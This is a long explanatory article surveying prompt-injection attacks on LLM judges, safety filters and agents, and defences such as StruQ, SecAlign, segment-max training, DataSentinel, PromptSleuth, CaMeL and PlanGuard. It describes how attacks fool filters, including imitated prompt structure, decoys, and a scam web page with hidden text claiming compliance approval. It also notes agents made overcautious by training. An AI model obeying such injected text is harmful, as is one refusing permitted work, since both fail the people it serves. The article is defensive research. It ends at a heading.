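No template is best for every model. Arena-Hard, which makes the judge write its own answer first, worked perfectly with Llama and almost never with Mistral. Some failures may be ordinary mistakes, since these are small models and two of the six translation directions involved Yoruba. But ordinary mistakes can't explain why the same model judging the same translations went from 0% to 73%.

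Li and colleagues then improved the Arena-Hard template by replacing one component at a time and keeping whatever reduced the failures. They used only one judge, OpenChat, and one language pair, yet Mistral's failure rate under the same attack fell from 96% to 14%. Adjusting a wrapper can therefore greatly reduce failures, but a developer can't tell how robust a wrapper is by reading it. A wrapper that works well with one model may also do badly with another.

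Two further findings suggest that filtering is one of the harder jobs for a judge. Li and colleagues and the survey both report that judges are harder to mislead when they compare two texts than when they score one alone, and a filter has nothing to compare the customer's email with. Under attack, judges chose the poor answer in about 30% of comparisons in mathematics and logic, where an answer is right or wrong, but in about 70% of comparisons between summaries. Deciding whether an email is safe looks more like grading a summary. A narrower question, such as whether the email tells the assistant to do something, might make the filter harder to mislead, though neither source tested this.

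Some attacks counted as successful in this literature would not get a payload past a filter. For judges that give scores, Li and colleagues count any rise in the score, after correcting for quality, as a success. By that standard, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time, but the average rise was only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of that size would change a filter's verdict only if the email was already close to the threshold.

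Some of the attacks don't involve any of the five questions. The survey describes one that inserts small symbols into unsafe text without changing what it means. The attack reduced detection by about 12% on average, but for the safety model ShieldLM, detection fell from 71.9% to 3.5%. Pant and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of failure, where the decision changes even though the meaning stays the same.

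Li and colleagues also tried PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud. Ready-made attacks barely changed its scores. When they combined an automated search with long irrelevant text, the scores for the same flawed answer swung widely as the amount of text changed. They tested this on only one answer, so the result shows that the service can fail this way but not how often.

### Text addressed to AI reviewers on the web

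The clearest real case is a web page that researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported in December 2025. It sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and it contained hidden text for any AI system that might review the advertisement. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes this text as an attempt to replace the reviewer's instructions and get the advertisement approved, partly by claiming that a compliance team had already checked it. The researchers believe it was the first reported malicious attempt to get past an AI advertising review this way. They know of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked on a deployed system.

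Claims of earlier approval were fairly weak against Shieldstral. Kanwat tried four kinds of forged verdict or approval on 200 blocked requests, and these got 6–19% of the requests through, compared with 96% for imitated structure. The scammer's method might still work on a general-purpose model, and a 6% success rate may be enough for a scammer who can put up hundreds of pages.

Unit 42 also lists earlier cases, including CVs with hidden instructions for AI recruiting tools to favour the candidate, and academic papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to write a positive report. It describes the real-world cases before the advertising one as mostly low-impact or anecdotal. This caution is more believable because Unit 42's employer sells protection against such attacks and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

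Its article begins with an instruction for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses. A filter that blocks any text containing instructions for a model would block this page, much as Willison expected an injection filter to block his own article.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) measured how often models complied with injected prompts that were already on public websites. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the input kept the page's structure, because the structure gave the models clues about what they were reading. A filter that receives only the words of an email may lose similar clues, such as whether a sentence was hidden from human readers. The shop's developer could have the software label hidden text before the filter reads it.

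The lack of confirmed successes is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack on a reviewer is harder to notice than one on a chatbot, which usually produces a strange reply that somebody sees. If a reviewer is fooled, a scam advertisement goes live looking like every other approved advertisement, and the person who wrote the hidden text has no reason to report it. The company that runs the reviewer could search its approved pages for text addressed to an AI, and the shop could do the same with the emails its filter has passed.

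## Marking the text under review and training the filter to respect the mark

An obvious fix is to mark where the customer's text begins and ends, so that the filter doesn't have to guess. The string or token used for this is called a boundary marker. Developers have tried markers ranging from quotation marks to tokens that nobody can type. Better markers are harder to forge, but even an unforgeable one helps very little if the filter hasn't learned what it means.

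### From a warning to a reserved token

The simplest repair is to leave the email unmarked and add a sentence to the wrapper telling the model to ignore instructions in the email. This relies on the model recognising those instructions and ranking the warning above them. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tested a similar warning on Llama 7B, with the model as the target of the attack. Their strongest handwritten attack imitated the end of one task and the start of another. It succeeded 96% of the time with no defence, 83% with a warning before the untrusted text, and 39% with a reminder of the real task after it.

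The same warning may affect another model differently. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the warning, the success rate of the best of three attacks fell from 51% to 35% on Llama 3 8B but rose from 75% to 79% on Llama 7B.

A warning also does little against imitated structure, and it made no difference on Shieldstral. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) added one sentence telling five target models to treat the user's message as data. On two of them, plain injected instructions then succeeded at most 4% of the time, but an imitated message boundary still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

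Quotation marks work only if the model treats quoted words as somebody else's and the attacker doesn't close the quotation. In the StruQ tests, quotation marks reduced the attack's success rate only to 85%. A symbol at the start of every line is harder to escape because each line is marked separately. But the attacker can still write opening lines that look like part of the wrapper, as one attacker did against the 2022 evaluator.

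A random string at each end of the prompt stops an attacker from preparing a matching end mark in advance. Aligned AI offered this in 2022 only as a stopgap. Its designers thought the proper solution was to make the model treat the user's prompt as "strongly typed", retraining it if necessary. In programming, the term describes data that a program can use only in ways its type allows.

PICT, a 2023 variant of their evaluator, put the same ten-letter string before and after the prompt and explained the string's purpose to the model. It also dropped the famous persona and replaced the yes-or-no answer with a safety rating from 0 to 5. It gave 0 to adapted versions of two attacks that had got past the original, and 5 to the question about a ten-year-old's birthday. Because PICT made several changes at once, these results may not be due to the string. The string was also fixed and public, so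 an attacker could have copied it.

Even a new random string for each request works only if the model looks for the matching end mark and ignores any earlier text that resembles one. Kanwat tested this on Shieldstral with an attack that had got all 75 otherwise blocked requests past the filter. With a random string around the text, the attack still got 93% of them through.

Escaping alters any label in the email that looks like one of the wrapper's own, for example by changing its brackets. Kanwat predicted that this would fix the problem, but 88% of requests still got through, as did 91% when the labels were deleted instead. These repairs can work only if the model responds to no labels except the exact ones on the developer's list, and Shieldstral responded to all seven styles of label that Kanwat tried. Yang and colleagues saw the same in their target models, where an injected instruction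 succeeded 62% of the time on its own and 93% of the time when it followed a misspelled copy of the model's own markers.

Separate message roles work only if the model gives the system message more authority and nothing in the user message can pass for a new message. They weren't enough to protect gpt-oss-safeguard from imitated structure.

A reserved token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that developers set aside for marking structure. The software inserts the token's number directly, and ideally nothing a customer types can produce that number. But in all 256 widely downloaded chat models that Yang and colleagues checked, typing a reserved token's name into a message could produce the real token. The setting that developers usually recommend to prevent this still left 57% of the models exposed, because it covers only tokens that the publisher has registered as special, and many publishers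 don't register the markers for tool calls and reasoning.

Yang and colleagues' solution is to remove the tokens' names from the table that converts text to numbers, so only the software can insert them. With a bare task instruction, this lowered the success rate of imitated message boundaries only from 99.9% to 92.8%, because the imitations still looked like boundaries. But the protected tokens are worth combining with the warning, because on the two models where the warning had failed against imitation, using both lowered the attack's success rate to 50% and 23%.

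To mark the text under review for Shieldstral, Kanwat chose two tokens that the model had never used and checked that no text could produce them. A developer has to repeat this check for each model. On ShieldGemma, text could produce 242 of the 249 added tokens even with the protective setting on.

### Why a mark needs training

A model learns what a token means from the texts in which it appears, so a model that has never seen the marking tokens hasn't learned to treat everything up to the closing mark as one document. The email inside the marks may contain what looks like a complete question with its own document, and the filter has been trained to answer such questions. Kanwat found that the two reserved tokens gave Shieldstral no protection until it was trained to use them.

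Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, showed that training the marks alone can make a model ignore instructions in the data. They left the target model unchanged and trained only the vectors of four new tokens, which marked the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time. When they trained four tokens the same way but placed them all at the front of the prompt, attacks succeeded 23% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore depends on placing the tokens at the boundaries. The test with forged markers is less convincing, because its five fixed forgeries were also in the training data.

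Combining reserved markers with training goes back to Chen and colleagues' StruQ. Its software puts markers, which are reserved tokens, between the developer's instruction and the data, and deletes any copies of them from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into another.

The model then trains on ordinary tasks, about half of them unaltered. In up to a quarter, the data ends with a second instruction, and in up to another quarter, the data contains a forged ending with made-up markers. The correct answer always responds only to the developer's instruction.

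After this training, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Automated searches did better, and one that used the model's internal gradients succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The reserved tokens may have added little security. When Chen and colleagues used ordinary text markers instead, with the same training and with the software still removing forged copies, the best forged-marker attack succeeded 1% of the time, the same as with reserved tokens.

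SecAlign also trains the model on wrong answers. Each training example pairs an answer to the developer's instruction with an answer to the injected one, and training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. On Llama 3 8B, the strongest automated attack succeeded 8% of the time against SecAlign and 45% against StruQ.

A filter would probably gain less than a chatbot from the second answer. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier has few possible outputs, so making the right one more likely almost automatically makes the wrong one less likely. If a filter can only output yes or no, raising the probability of "no" lowers that of "yes". A chatbot has practically endless possible answers, so training it to give one good answer may barely change the probability of a particular bad one.

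### The 2026 successors

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped design StruQ, present *SecOPD* as a successor to this training. SecOPD gives untrusted text its own message role. During training, the model answers a prompt that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model, given the same prompt without the injection, scores each token of the answer. Tokens that make sense only because of the injection get a low score. If the model does the real task but obeys the attacker in the last sentence of its answer, training can correct that sentence and leave the rest alone.

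Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, with an attacking model trained separately against each defence and allowed ten tries per example. The attacker succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. A set of fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 28.9% of the time, making it look much safer than it was.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. It found that earlier training could make an agent too wary of its tools. In one example, the original agent retrieved a verification code and completed a password change that the user had authorised. After the training, the agent asked the user for the code instead of retrieving it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) also links this kind of training to shortcuts and false refusals.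 With RAISED, the success rate of attacks on a Gemma agent fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. However, the tests used only fixed attacks, so the 1.0% may be too low, like Meta-SecAlign's 28.9%.

SecOPD and RAISED both train a target to behave as though the injection weren't there. Training a filter this way would be dangerous, because the injected text may be the harmful part. A customer could write an innocent question about a parcel, imitate the end of the filter's task, and then add an instruction to refund the order. A filter that had learned to ignore everything after the false ending would pass the email.

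### Segment-max training

Kanwat's method, called segment-max self-distillation, trains the filter to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. It works in four steps:

1. Kanwat keeps a frozen copy of the original filter, f₀, which gives any text a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
2. A program builds training attacks from a request, some imitation labels and a substitute text, or decoy, that the attacker would like the filter to grade instead. The program has put the pieces together, so it knows where each one begins and ends.
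3. The frozen copy scores the request alone, the decoy alone and the whole text. The highest of these scores becomes the target.
4. The filter in training reads the whole text in its normal wrapper, and the program adjusts the filter to bring its score closer to the target.

For a text c made up of segments s, the target in step 3 is

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max over segments s of f₀(s) )

Suppose the request scores 0.97 on its own and the decoy 0.02. The frozen copy is open to the same trick as the original filter, so it gives the whole text only 0.10. The target is the largest of the three, 0.97. The filter in training will probably also start near 0.10, and the training penalty for a score p and a target t is

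−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

With a target of 0.97, the penalty is about 2.24 at a score of 0.10 and about 0.13 at 0.97, so training pushes the score up. The target would still be 0.97 if the decoy came before the harmful request.

The formula includes the whole text because some harm appears only when the parts are combined. The shop's email might score 0.10 and the note on the order 0.15, but the two together 0.80, which then becomes the target. If the original filter doesn't detect the combined harm, the trained one won't learn to detect it either.

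Kanwat trained Shieldstral on 5,000 texts, each in its original form and in two altered versions, with nearly all the altered versions being attacks. Kanwat also included 1,250 harmless texts with labels and headings, such as forms, chat logs and lists of frequently asked questions, to teach the filter not to block a text for its structure alone. Training took about 17 minutes on one high-end gaming graphics card. In use, the filter reads each text once and does not need to find the segments.

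To test whether the maximum mattered, Kanwat also trained a version whose target was the original text's score alone, much as in SecOPD and RAISED. This version resisted imitation nearly as well as the segment-max version, but it blocked only 0.8% of cases in which harmful text followed a harmless text and a forged ending. The segment-max version blocked all of these cases, or at least 95% when the harmful text was new to it.

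### What the training stopped and what a search still found

Kanwat tested the filters on attacks not used in training, which had new kinds of imitation, new decoys and new forged questions. The first column of figures counts only requests that the filter blocked when unaltered. For the last column, an automated search tried up to 300 times to get each of 50 blocked requests past the filter.

| Version of Shieldstral | Held-out attacks passed | Harmless structured text blocked | Requests the search got through |
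|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 5.8% | 50 of 50 |
| Reserved tokens, no training | 76.8% | 6.8% | not tested |
| Original with a pattern detector | 23.2% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Original, scoring each segment separately | 23.4% | 9.8% | not tested |
| Segment-max training (two runs) | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 47 of 50 |
| Segment-max training and reserved tokens | 0.9% | 5.8% | 34 of 50 |

The pattern detector blocks any text that contains a label from a fixed English list and sends everything else to the original filter. It missed only attacks with labels in other languages, which a longer list would catch. The bigger problem is that it blocks more than half of ordinary forms, chat logs and similar texts. Splitting the text at the same labels and scoring each piece causes far fewer false alarms and misses almost the same set of attacks.

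Against attacks like those in its training, the trained filter is much better than any of these, and the reserved tokens add almost nothing. Training didn't help the filter catch harmful text that contained no attack, though. It caught only about 47% both before and after training. With a typical held-out attack added, the original filter would block about 12% of harmful requests and the trained one about 46%.

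The search had an advantage over the fixed attacks because it received the filter's score after every try and kept improving its best attempt. Even without that feedback, a low miss rate gives little protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 tries would succeed about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95.

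However, the 47 requests didn't get past the trained filter by luck. A second search tried all 654 forms in Kanwat's catalogue of attacks, plus 30 variations, and got only four of the 50 requests through. The successful search found weaknesses that the training had hardly covered. All its successful attempts used real user prompts as decoys, and in 34 of the 47 the imitation came before the request, an order used in fewer than 2% of the training attacks.

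The filter therefore seems to have learned to resist many related imitations without learning the general rule that everything in the slot is one document. The 1% miss rate is a fair estimate for an attacker who picks from the catalogue, while the 47 out of 50 figure is a fair estimate for one who can measure the filter's response and search for new attacks.

About half of the remaining problem is unrelated to boundaries. For 26 of the 47 requests, the search could also succeed by adding harmless prompts without imitation labels. A better mark wouldn't help against these additions, because the filter may correctly identify the text to grade and still score it too low.

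The search is the only test in which the reserved tokens clearly helped, reducing successful attacks from 47 to 34 out of 50 requests. That comparison is based on only one training run of each version. Kanwat also tried a gradient-based attack on 20 requests and got all of them past the filter trained without the tokens, but didn't run it on the version with them. A stronger attack might therefore get more than 34 of the 50 requests past that version.

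The shop's customer sees no score, which makes such a search much harder. But Kanwat has published a trained version of the filter, so anyone can run the search on a private copy. A shop using the same version would be vulnerable to whatever the search found.

Training on more varied attacks is an obvious next step. SecAlign had a similar weakness in 2024. Its training put the injected instruction at the end of the data, and in a later test, attacks placed at the start succeeded 11.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those at the end. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a newer recipe, SecAlign++, that puts the injection at the start in 45% of examples, at the end in another 45%, and uses forged endings in the rest. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on injections in one part of a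 conversation also became more robust to similar ones elsewhere. *LocalAlign* (2026) argues for harder training examples instead of fixed templates. Any of these might reduce the 47, but measuring the reduction would require a new search against the retrained filter.

### False alarms on other filters

Kanwat repeated the training on two smaller filters, with simpler tests that reused the same decoys. On Llama Guard 3, the share of held-out attacks that passed fell from 82.0% to 2.5%. On Qwen3Guard, the share fell from 9.5% to zero, which is weaker evidence because most of those attacks had already failed before the training.

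False alarms increased much more for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard than for Shieldstral. Kanwat added imitation labels and a harmless decoy to harmless texts, so nothing in them warranted a block. The false-alarm rate on these texts rose from 0.2% to 0.7% for Shieldstral, from 2.4% to 22.5% for Llama Guard 3, and from 10.5% to 25.9% for Qwen3Guard. Kanwat doesn't know why the increases were so large for the latter two. These models may have partly learned to treat the imitation itself as a sign of harm, which the 1,250 harmless structured examples should have prevented.

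The false alarms seem to occur only in texts that imitate a filter's format. On ordinary forms and chat logs, both filters blocked about as much as before, although most of those test texts were also used in training. Honest customers of the shop will almost never write an email that looks like a filter's prompt, but a company that sells AI software may receive such emails every day, because its customers paste their own prompts and templates into support requests.

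## Using the filter's own susceptibility as a detector

Known-answer detection uses an easily diverted model as a detector, whereas segment-max training, like the earlier StruQ and SecAlign, tries to make a model harder to divert. The software tells the filter to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the answer doesn't contain the string, the filter has probably followed an instruction in the text instead, so the software blocks the text. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima.

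### A clean email and a hostile one

Suppose the shop switches to this scheme. For each email, the software picks a new random string, say KVRMTQA. The wrapper tells the filter to repeat KVRMTQA once and ignore the email below it.

One customer asks when a late parcel will arrive. The filter answers "KVRMTQA". The software finds the string and passes the email. Another customer asks the same question but adds an instruction to issue an unearned refund. The filter starts following that instruction and writes that the refund is on its way. The string is missing, so the software blocks the email.

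This filter isn't asked to judge whether the email is safe, so the customer's sentence assuring any checking model that the email is harmless can backfire. If the filter replies by agreeing, its reply lacks the string the software checks for, and the software blocks the email.

In symbols, where *g* is the filter, *d* the instruction to repeat the string, *k* the string and *x* the text under review, the software blocks *x* if

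k ∉ g(d + x)

A false alarm occurs when a harmless email distracts the filter, for instance if it answers the question about the parcel. A miss occurs when the filter follows the wrapper's instruction despite the injected one, so a model that resists injection well is a poor detector.

Such misses can do harm even when the target resists injection as well as the filter does. Liu and colleagues used models trained with StruQ and SecAlign as both filter and target. As filters, they missed 99% and 95%, respectively, of attacks that an automated search had adapted to the scheme. About one in 20 of the missed texts still made the target do the attacker's task. The target's accuracy on its real task also fell, from 65% to 45% with StruQ and from 70% to 50% with SecAlign. The filter and the target get different instructions before the payload, so a payload that fails on one may still work on the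 other.

### Training as a game

DataSentinel fine-tunes the filter to be easier to divert, but to still repeat the string when the text is clean. The training is a game between the filter and a simulated attacker.

Both sides' objectives use a loss, ℓ, which measures how unlikely a model is to produce a given output. It is minus the logarithm of the output's probability, so it is close to 0 when the model is almost certain to produce that output. The attacker chooses a hostile text *x′* to maximise

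−ℓ(k, g(d + x′)) − α ℓ(y, f(t + x′))

The first term is higher when the filter is more likely to print the string. The second is higher when the target *f*, working under its own instruction *t*, is more likely to produce *y*, the output the attacker wants. The number α sets how much the second goal counts. The defender adjusts the filter to minimise

β × mean ℓ(k, g(d + x)) − mean ℓ(k, g(d + x′))

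The first mean covers clean texts and the second covers hostile ones, and β sets the weight on avoiding false alarms. Suppose the filter prints the string with probability 99% after a clean email and 90% after a hostile one. If β is 1, the total is about 0.01 − 0.11 = −0.10. If training lowers the second probability to 1%, the total falls to 0.01 − 4.61 = −4.60.

Together, the two objectives give the full problem:

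min over g of { mean of max over x′ [ −ℓ(k, g(d + x′)) − α ℓ(y, f(t + x′)) ] + β × mean ℓ(k, g(d + x)) }

The program can only approximate the solution. It searches for hostile texts that get past the current filter, then trains the filter on those and on clean texts, and repeats this cycle for a total of three rounds. The simulated attacker knows the secret string, which a real attacker wouldn't. Training used 500 summarisation examples and took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost roughly $0.90 to rent.

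Liu and colleagues tested the result on seven language tasks, including spam detection and grammar correction, using each as both the application's task and the attacker's. The table compares three ways of using the same small model, Mistral 7B, as a filter. Its last column gives the range across injected tasks for one automatically optimised attack.

| Use of Mistral 7B | Clean texts blocked | Hostile texts missed |
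|---|---|---|
| Asked directly whether the text contains injected instructions | 89–100% | 8–100% |
| Known-answer detection, no training | 1–10% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |

DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections for any pairing of tasks across all nine existing attacks. The result in the top row probably comes from using a weak model, since PromptArmor's larger models answered a similar question almost perfectly. If a developer can only use a small model, though, repeating a string looked like a much easier task for it than judging an email.

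Liu and colleagues also adapted attacks to DataSentinel. It missed at most 6% of them, except when the application's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis. In that case, 87% of the attacks produced by an automated search got through. The attacker needs no injected instruction there, because well-chosen words can change the model's answer while it keeps doing its proper task. Similarly, a customer's false claim that a parcel never arrived contains no competing instruction for the shop's filter to follow.

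Requests to reveal a hidden system prompt may also lack an obvious attempt to take over the model. DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of these requests in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026).

### What a correct answer proves

The scheme assumes that an injected instruction completely displaces the instruction to repeat the string. If so, a filter that has switched to the attacker's task won't print the string, so an answer that contains it shows that the filter hasn't followed an injected instruction.

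The customer can't guess the string, because there are about eight billion possible strings of seven capital letters. But the string is in the filter's prompt, in the same stream of tokens as the payload, so the filter could print it for the wrong reason even if the customer doesn't know it.

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found that the assumption can fail. DataSentinel missed 46.5–98.7% of attacks adapted to the scheme, depending on the injected task, while the same model without the training missed 4.5–11.7%. But the untrained model is not a usable substitute, because it also blocked 79–100% of clean texts. Liu and colleagues' untrained Mistral had blocked only 1–10%, so the method seems very sensitive to the exact model or setup. *The Attacker Moves Second* also reports that adaptive attacks got past DataSentinel in every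 case tested.

A miss can happen in two ways. The filter may resist the injected instruction, with probability ε₁, or it may follow the injected instruction and print the string anyway, with probability ε₂. The miss rate is then

ε₁ + ε₂

DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by making the filter easier to divert, but this also raises ε₂ for attacks adapted to the scheme. For older attacks, ε₂ is nearly zero, which explains the excellent results on fixed tests.

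Choudhary and colleagues doubt that the obvious repairs would be enough. Training on adapted attacks would have to teach the filter to follow most injected instructions but not these, and an attacker can word them in endless ways. Hiding the wrapper's wording wouldn't help much, because the filter's task of repeating a string is still recognisably different from the target's job. The software could test every slice of the email, but a 1,000-token email has 500,500 continuous slices. They conclude that a robust detector can't depend on the filter following the injected instruction, which leaves something like an ordinary classifier. They also suggest examining which parts of the input influence the model's answer.

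For the shop, a missing string is more informative than a correct one. The software could block an email when the string is missing and send it to an ordinary filter when the string is present. That would make sense only if legitimate emails rarely made the string go missing.

### Harmless instructions and long emails

Honest emails may cause many false alarms because customers often give instructions, such as asking the shop to send a replacement to a different address. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that DataSentinel might mistake harmless instructions for injections.

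Two of DataSentinel's designers returned to this problem in *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a detector that doesn't use a secret string. It sorts texts into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, those with an instruction that fits it, and those with no relevant instruction. Ideally, the request to change the delivery address would go in the second class.

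AlignSentinel uses the model's attention scores to tell the classes apart. These scores measure how strongly the model draws on one token when processing another. AlignSentinel collects them for every token in the suspect text paired with every token in the higher-priority instruction, and a small classifier then uses them to assign one of the three labels. Because this requires access to the model's internals, the shop couldn't do it through an ordinary commercial interface.

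In tests with injected instructions in tool results, DataSentinel blocked up to 48% of harmless texts and missed up to 31% of hostile ones, depending on the subject area. It did worse when the instructions were in the user's message. AlignSentinel's error rates were at most 1% in both settings, but the comparison favours it because, unlike DataSentinel, it was trained on examples from the same benchmark. On a separate benchmark, the better version of AlignSentinel missed 4–10% of conflicting instructions in user messages and almost none in tool results.

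Long texts are an even bigger problem for the secret string. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), including four of DataSentinel's five designers, tested DataSentinel on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They report that it blocked 54% of clean code reviews, 77% of clean email threads, 99% of clean CVs and every clean academic paper. Untrained known-answer detection blocked everything. The 2025 tests used much shorter texts, some only a sentence long. A short question about a parcel might still get through, but a customer's reply below six earlier messages would probably be blocked.

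### Checking whether the task belongs

PromptSleuth doesn't depend on diverting the filter. It compares what the text asks for with what the application is supposed to do. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, argue that attackers can change the wording of an injection endlessly but still have to introduce an unauthorised task. A general-purpose model performs the check in three steps:

1. It summarises the application's tasks, and those in the text under review, in two to five words each.
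2. It labels each pairing of an application task with a task from the text as related or unrelated.
3. It groups the related tasks and flags the input if an unrelated one is left over.

For the shop, the application's task might be "handle customer emails". A question about a parcel is related to that task, but an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger probably isn't. If the application has several tasks, the exact rule matters. Wang and colleagues' published prompt flags the input if any pair of tasks is unrelated, while their algorithm flags only a task unrelated to all the others. The prompt's rule could block a parcel question because it is unrelated to issuing refunds.

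They tested PromptSleuth on DataSentinel's benchmark, AgentDojo and a new benchmark of their own. The new benchmark includes forged system instructions, payloads disguised as ordinary data or split into pieces, and attempts to sway the model with emotional appeals, rewards or threats. Its hardest level mixes several legitimate and hostile tasks in one prompt. Each cell below gives the share of harmless inputs blocked, then the share of hostile inputs missed.

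| Benchmark | DataSentinel | PromptArmor | PromptSleuth with GPT-4.1-mini | PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel's | 0% / 0% | 0.7% / 3.7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| PromptSleuth's | 5.0% / 66.7% | 9.3% / 8.3% | 14.5% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.01% / 48.8% | 3.6% / 11.7% | 2.9% / 5.3% | 2.4% / 3.4% |

GPT-4.1-mini's false alarms came mainly from documents containing passages that looked like tasks. GPT-5-mini made far fewer of these mistakes but took 13.6 seconds per check, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4.1-mini. In a test of 100 prompts, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano missed 44% of attacks, partly because it labelled unrelated tasks as related.

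The comparison with DataSentinel needs some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report that DataSentinel's miss rate on their benchmark was 0% at the easy level, 55% at medium and 28% at hard. The overall rate of 66.7% is higher than all three, so it cannot be an average of them. The attacks also came from fixed sets and were not adapted to PromptSleuth.

Even a perfect relatedness test would have trouble with the shop's refund, because issuing refunds is part of the support assistant's job. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the user wants the cheapest hotel and the instruction is to book the most expensive one. The two tasks are nearly identical. They recommend defining the permitted tasks more precisely, and the shop could specify "issue refunds that staff have approved". But summarizing the email as "issue refund" would leave out who had asked for it.

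## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

One way to help the second model keep track of who asked for a refund is to show it requests only from people allowed to give orders. When a member of the shop's staff asks for a draft reply, the assistant reads the customer's email and proposes an action. The software sends the second model the staff member's request and the proposed action, but not the email. If the action is a refund, the second model can detect that nobody on the staff asked for one. It also never receives the customer's sentence assuring any checking model that the email is harmless.

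Like the text filters described so far, this second model has a wrapper and gives a verdict. But it is an action filter, so it judges what the target is about to do instead of what the target is about to read.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives a reason for judging actions separately. A model can detect harmful writing by reading it, but it can't tell from a refund command whether the refund is harmful. That depends on whether the refund exceeds the authority somebody granted, which the command doesn't record. The paper concludes that training the target can't make its actions safe, and that something has to check each action at the point where it would take effect.

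### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed building an assistant from two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores that text and gives the privileged model only labels for it. The privileged model can therefore request a summary of an email labelled "$VAR1" and have it displayed without seeing either the email or the summary. It may read the quarantined model's output directly only when software can verify that output, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would defeat the protection.

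Google DeepMind's CaMeL closes a gap in that pattern, which Willison (2025) explained in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its original plan but sends the document to the wrong person. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a small program, and the software that runs the program labels every value with its source and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. The software checks those labels against a fixed policy before running any tool. Because the address came from the notes, the software can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

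Neither design depends on a model recognising an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL is substantially more secure than marking the untrusted data or repeating the user's request after it, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and DeepMind's researchers worry that users who get too many approval requests will start approving them all.

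*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that untrusted text is guaranteed not to divert the plan only if the quarantined model has no influence over which steps run. If a member of staff tells the assistant to "do whatever this customer needs", the assistant has to find out what the customer's email asks for before it can plan the task, so the email influences which steps run.

### Checking actions against a plan

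Most current products keep a single agent that reads everything, and add an isolated check on its actions. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, tested a simple version. A planner model sees only the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes down the tool calls it expects the task to need. The agent then does the work, and the software intercepts each call it makes:

1. If the call matches the plan exactly, the software runs it.
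2. If the plan doesn't include that tool at all, the software blocks the call.
3. If the plan includes the tool but with different arguments, another model decides whether the difference is innocent.

They tested PlanGuard on 1,054 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, using an agent told to obey any command it found in a tool's results. Without a defence, 72.8% of the attacks succeeded. With PlanGuard, none did, and the false-alarm rate was 1.49%. The model in the third step is meant to prevent false alarms. Without it, the false-alarm rate was 27% on one part of the benchmark and 38% on the other, because the planner and the agent often wrote the same thing slightly differently, such as "last_week" and "lastweek".

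The zero is probably due in large part to the benchmark, which uses 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attackers' goals. The second step blocks any attack that needs a tool outside the plan, without relying on a model's judgment. An attack that uses a planned tool with the wrong argument, such as the refund tool with an inflated amount, is harder to stop. The model in the third step judges that call, and it also reads the agent's reasoning. The agent has read the payload by then, so its reasoning can pass the attacker's arguments to this model, which isn't fully isolated as the planner is. InjecAgent's attacks were not written to target this model.

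### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

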